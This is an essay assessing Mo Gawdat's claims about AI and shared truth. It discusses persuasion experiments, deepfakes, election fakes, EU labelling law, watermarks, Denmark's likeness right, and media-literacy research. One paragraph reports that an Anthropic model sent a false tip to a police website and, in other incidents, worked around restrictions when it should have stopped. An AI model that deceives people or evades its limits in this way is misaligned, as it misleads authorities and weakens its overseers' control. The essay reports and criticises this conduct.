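Researchers have done the least to measure the loss of shared facts. To test for it properly, they would need to follow large groups for years, see whether people in them came to agree on fewer basic facts, and separate the effect of AI from everything else that divides people. Most studies measure something narrower, such as whether a message changes one person's mind.

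Conversational AI can change people's political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a better reason for concern than Gawdat's story about brunettes and blondes, because nobody can check dozens of claims in the middle of a conversation. However, the participants had signed up to talk politics with a chatbot, whereas people outside an experiment can close the window.

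Fake pictures and video seem to have a weaker effect than many people expect. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed false stories to 982 Americans. For the story about the disappearance of flight MH370, the AI-generated version was no more credible than plain text. A study described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* found that deepfakes made viewers think worse of politicians even when the viewers knew they were fake. This supports Gawdat's claim that information can affect people who don't believe it. But the ill feeling had largely faded by the end of the week, which counts against his claim that the effect lasts "forever".

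Elections have not produced the clear "patient zero" that Gawdat expected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They did not measure the effect on votes. No study has shown that deepfakes changed the result of a national election, though such an effect would be very hard to detect in a close race.

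Campaigns have since become bolder. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that, before the 2026 midterms, a conservative nonprofit group released several AI-generated advertisements that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. By September, experts worried that voters would start doubting real material as well as falling for fakes, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Research on how these advertisements affected the November vote will take longer.

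The best-known sceptics are Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. They said false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people saw little of it because they didn't look for it. Making more of it, or making it look better, would therefore change little, because misinformation is limited by how many people want it and whether it reaches them. Simon and Altay held to this view after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), though the "Yet" suggests they could change their minds.

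An episode from Sudan supports their argument about demand. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a faked recording in which the Sudanese general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan appeared to order attacks on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the public's reaction. People mostly distrusted the recording, chiefly because it clashed with their politics. Some believed it was real and explained it away. Those who distrusted it reached the right answer without any skill at detecting fakes, and the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording they disliked.

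Farid is much more alarmed than the sceptics. He thinks Americans already live in several "alternate realities", and he blames feeds that track what each person likes and show them more of it. Gawdat says much the same about recommendation engines. The sceptics also consider distribution decisive. Their argument is a good reply to Gawdat's fear of fake video but a poor one to his complaint about feeds, because if distribution limits what people believe, whoever controls it has a great deal of power.

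Chatbots could further weaken the sceptics' argument, because someone who asks a chatbot a factual question already wants an answer, and that answer doesn't have to compete for attention in a feed. Farid worries that a few owners could end up controlling what most people learn, and says that Elon Musk has already had his chatbot Grok altered when it gave answers he disliked. Such control could plausibly lead to a loss of shared facts, but this is more a warning than evidence that the loss is already happening.

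### Is human misuse the cause?

Fraud and political fakes fit Gawdat's view that people, not machines, are doing the harm, because the people behind them had dishonest purposes and AI made those easier to carry out. Müller and Choong cite a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Farid describes one very large employer that caught 1,800 suspected North Koreans trying to infiltrate it. In politics, somebody decided to distort what Talarico had said.

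Chatbots can give invented facts without anyone intending to deceive. When a student asks for a reference and gets a book that doesn't exist, both the student and the company that built the chatbot wanted a real one. The persuasion experiments fall between deliberate deception and unintended error. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make the models persuasive, and the models became less accurate as a side effect.

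The hardest case for Gawdat happened in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described it that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The tip was marked as spam, so the damage was small, but it was sent to people whose job is to establish facts, and nobody had told the model to deceive them.

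Gawdat could reply that people chose to build the model, connect it to the internet and let it act without enough supervision. He would be right, and Anthropic is responsible for what happened. But this reply changes his claim. If every harm counts as human misuse because a human switched the machine on, no event could count against him, and we can no longer use the claim to decide whether to worry about liars or about faulty software. A law against malicious deepfakes might deter a fraudster, but it would not have stopped the false tip. The useful precautions there were tighter limits on what the model could reach and someone watching what it did.

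## Would his remedies protect the truth?

Gawdat wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI, and he wants individuals to become harder to fool. Laws like the ones he suggests now exist or are on their way. They should make it riskier to publish a fake of a real person, and they will make some AI content easier to identify. They will do little about manipulative feeds or lying leaders, which trouble him more. His advice to individuals addresses the lying, but experiments suggest such advice can also make people doubt accurate news.

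### The hammer

Near the end of the August 2025 interview, Bartlett asked what listeners could press for politically. Gawdat answered that governments should regulate the use of AI, not AI itself. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill a person, though the law can make killing with a hammer a crime. When Bartlett asked for the AI equivalent, Gawdat said that anyone who produces AI-generated content must mark it, because "We cannot start fooling each other."

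The analogy follows from his view that the near-term danger is people misusing AI, and it is partly right. People can use the same voice-cloning software to restore a patient's lost voice or to impersonate a chief executive, and nothing in its design separates the two uses. Fraud is also a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses.

But a hammer is an unusually simple tool. Its maker can't stop it hitting a skull, whereas the makers of an image generator can program it to refuse requests for naked pictures of a named person, just as many colour photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. A hammer also leaves the manufacturer's control when someone buys it, while most people use AI on a company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and change the software quickly. The analogy works better for models that people download and run themselves. Gawdat's own example of the car would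 have been a better comparison, because the law punishes dangerous drivers and also requires cars to have brakes and seat belts.

In his own example of marking videos, only honest people will comply if the duty falls solely on the person who makes the video. For a forger's video to carry a mark, the company behind the generator has to build marking into the software, and requiring that is a rule about design, not use. Gawdat himself went beyond regulating use. Moments later he asked investors not to fund any AI that they wouldn't want their daughter "to be at the receiving end of", including sex robots and autonomous weapons, which would stop some products from being made.

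### What European law requires

The law closest to Gawdat's proposal, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, regulates both the companies that build AI systems, which the Act calls providers, and the people and organisations that use them professionally, which it calls deployers. Providers must make sure that synthetic text, images, sound and video carry a mark that software can read. Deployers must tell the public when they publish a deepfake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers need transparency "embedded into the system's design and operation" by the time they put a system on the market.

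Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a late amendment to the Act gave generators already on sale before that date until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, while newer ones had to do so from the start. The duty to disclose deepfakes still took effect in August. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

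The same amendment contains an even clearer rule about design, so legislators evidently thought they could outlaw some tools. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the rule bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with a grace period that also ended on 2 December.

Article 50 still leaves large gaps. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is not a deployer and does not have to label it, although the generator's provider must still mark the file. A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes has no duty under Article 50 either, and the Commission can encourage but not require it to preserve the marks. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark. The labelling duty is also unlikely to deter a criminal who already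 intends to commit fraud.

AI-written text about matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Gawdat's book *Alive* would probably qualify for that exception, but his own rule, that all AI-generated content must carry a mark, has no exceptions. He discloses AI's involvement by presenting Trixie as a named voice in the book, but this doesn't tell readers how much of the remaining text AI drafted.

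### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

A visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" across the corner of a video, is the only kind of mark that viewers can read without special software. It is also the easiest to remove, because anyone who reposts the video can crop it out. Anyone can also add a label to a genuine recording, as a politician's supporters could do to an embarrassing video before circulating it.

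A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that an AI generator adds to the pixels, sound or wording of its output, too faint for people to notice but detectable by matching software. If the software finds the pattern, the content very probably came from a generator that uses it. Finding no pattern does not show that the content is genuine, because it could also come from a generator with no watermark or a different one, or editing could have damaged the pattern.

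Provenance is a record, attached to a file or kept elsewhere, of how the content was made and changed. In the best-known system, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program adds a digital signature to the record, and software can later check who signed it and whether anyone has altered the file since. Provenance is the only one of the three methods that helps defend genuine recordings against the liar's dividend. But a valid signature shows only where a file came from, not whether its contents are true, and a camera will also sign footage of a staged attack. A platform may also strip the record when a file is uploaded. If viewers came to expect a signature, they might dismiss a genuine video from a protester whose old phone can't add one.

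According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the EU's voluntary code of practice asks providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking because the methods fail in different ways. Combining them makes a mark less likely to disappear by accident, but it doesn't help with generators whose owners refuse to mark anything.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Gawdat assumes that people who know a video is AI-generated will no longer be fooled by it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The confession still affected judgements of guilt, even among participants who believed the warning. Labels are still worth having, but they don't fully remove a video's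 influence on the people who watch it.

Labels also reduce belief in things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third that of labelling a headline false. People seem to read "made by AI" as a mild form of "wrong", although whether AI made something doesn't determine whether it is accurate. Honest publishers therefore have a reason to avoid the label, since they lose credibility by using it.

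Labelling only some fakes risks making the unlabelled ones more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) studied a similar problem in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings that fact-checkers had disputed or rejected a story. When no headlines had warnings, people said they would consider sharing about 30 per cent of the false ones. When some of the false headlines had warnings, they would consider sharing only 16 per cent of those, but 36 per cent of the false headlines without warnings. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. Marking true headlines as verified removed the effect. These labels were verdicts on accuracy, so AI labels may work somewhat differently.

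Viewers have some reason to trust unlabelled content more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated and that 160 of those are labelled. Only 40 of the 840 unlabelled videos are then AI-generated, so the chance that an unlabelled video is synthetic has fallen from one in five to about one in 21. But those 40 will include most of the videos made to deceive, so a viewer who trusts unlabelled videos will usually be right, except about the ones that matter most.

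### A right to one's own face

Gawdat's other legal example was a right to one's own voice and likeness. He asked Bartlett whether the Norwegian government had proposed this, then settled for "one of the Scandinavian governments". He almost certainly meant Denmark. Its culture ministry announced such a proposal on 26 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture announced proposal to amend the Copyright Act*, less than six weeks before the interview came out.

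Denmark has moved more slowly than it planned. An earlier draft of the bill was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October. She hoped it would take effect around the new year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported, though parliament still had to approve it. Cyprus's parliament adopted a comparable right first, in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

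Gawdat described the right as copyright over one's existence, "so no AI can clone it". The Danish bill is narrower and would forbid people to share a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Because the bill regulates sharing rather than the design of the software, it fits the hammer analogy better than compulsory marking does. Its practical aim is to get platforms to take fakes down quickly, by letting the person imitated report the fake under the EU's existing rules on illegal content.

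The bill makes exceptions for satire, parody and criticism of the powerful. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) adds that the draft withdraws this protection from misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Courts would have to draw the line, which Stampe admits will be hard. Somebody once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She said she found it deeply intrusive, despite a note at the end calling it satire.

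Her example shows that the Danish right protects something other than truth, because a clearly labelled fake can violate the person in it without fooling anyone. By contrast, IP Helpdesk reports that French criminal law covers AI-generated imitations shared without consent only if their artificial origin is neither obvious nor stated. The Danish approach is better for someone who doesn't want to appear in other people's videos. It offers less to the public, because a politician could consent to a flattering fake of himself visiting flood victims, and a fake video of an explosion with nobody recognisable in it would not infringe anyone's likeness.

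Legal scholars object mainly to the use of copyright. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, call the proposal fundamentally flawed in its concepts and aims. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called it the right idea in the wrong legal framework, according to a question put to the minister in the Danish parliament in October 2025. Copyright exists largely so that people can license and sell creative work, but most victims of deepfakes want the material removed. Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, still considers the bill a valuable starting point for Europe, because it would let people keep control of their identities when impersonation is easy.

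A more practical worry is that a powerful person could use the right against genuine evidence. A minister caught on tape could report the recording as an unauthorised imitation, and a platform that can't reliably check might remove it to be safe. The bill would need a quick way to restore real recordings, or it could increase the liar's dividend.

Neither kind of law deals with most of what Gawdat says about truth, because feeds can mislead people with genuine videos and leaders can lie in person. The EU's Digital Services Act does more about feeds by requiring the largest platforms to offer one that isn't based on profiling the user.

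### Truth as a skill

Gawdat told Bartlett that people will need four skills: using AI, connecting with other people, finding the truth and behaving ethically so that AI learns from their example. To find the truth, he advised listeners to question everything, including what he had said that day. He told them to think four times about any slogan and to ask where their ideologies come from. Elsewhere he tells people to ask who profits.

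He also said he has 25 tips about truth, one of which is that "words mean a lot". He brought it up when Bartlett remarked that early humans killed each other a lot. Gawdat objected that a few leaders had ordered the killing, and that most people, left alone, are peaceful. He reasonably questioned who "humans" referred to, but his evidence was that 98 per cent of the people he knows wouldn't hit someone in the face. We can infer very little about prehistoric tribes from that. Examining a phrase can expose a hidden assumption, but checking whether the assumption is true takes separate evidence.

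Advice on spotting false news can work. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips that Facebook had promoted. The tips widened the gap between people's belief in mainstream headlines and in false ones by 26.5 per cent in the United States and by 17.5 per cent in a highly educated Indian sample. They had no measurable effect in a rural part of India. The tips were more specific than Gawdat's advice and included checking the source and looking for other reports of the same story.

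Making people more suspicious in general can also make them doubt what is true. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Belief in false claims fell, but so did belief in true ones. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes didn't help people identify manipulated videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real political ones. Gawdat has been giving audiences much the same warning since 2023.

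How much this matters depends on how much of what people normally read is accurate. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stories someone sees are accurate, and that a tip makes them 20 percentage points less likely to believe a false story but only 5 points less likely to believe an accurate one. Over those 100 stories, they will reject one more false story and nearly five more accurate ones. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued along these lines in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), and concluded that helping people to trust reliable news would usually do more good than making them warier of unreliable news. If half of what people saw were false, Gawdat's advice would look much better.

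Looking up who is behind a claim is a better skill to teach than thinking four times about it. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page to study it, and were sometimes fooled by a polished design or an official-looking name. The fact-checkers quickly left the page to look up who was behind it, and they reached better conclusions in less time. Thinking harder would not expose Gawdat's invented Stanford study of brunettes and blondes, but a search would turn up no such study. Searching works less well in the first hour after an explosion or an assassination, when no reliable source has reported anything yet and the sensible course is to wait.

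Gawdat offered Bartlett the golden rule as the only proven truth. The rule cannot establish whether a video is real, but it is useful advice for someone about to share one. Few people would want a stranger to pass on an unchecked recording of them, and anyone who applied the same standard to a recording of a politician they disliked would share fewer fakes.
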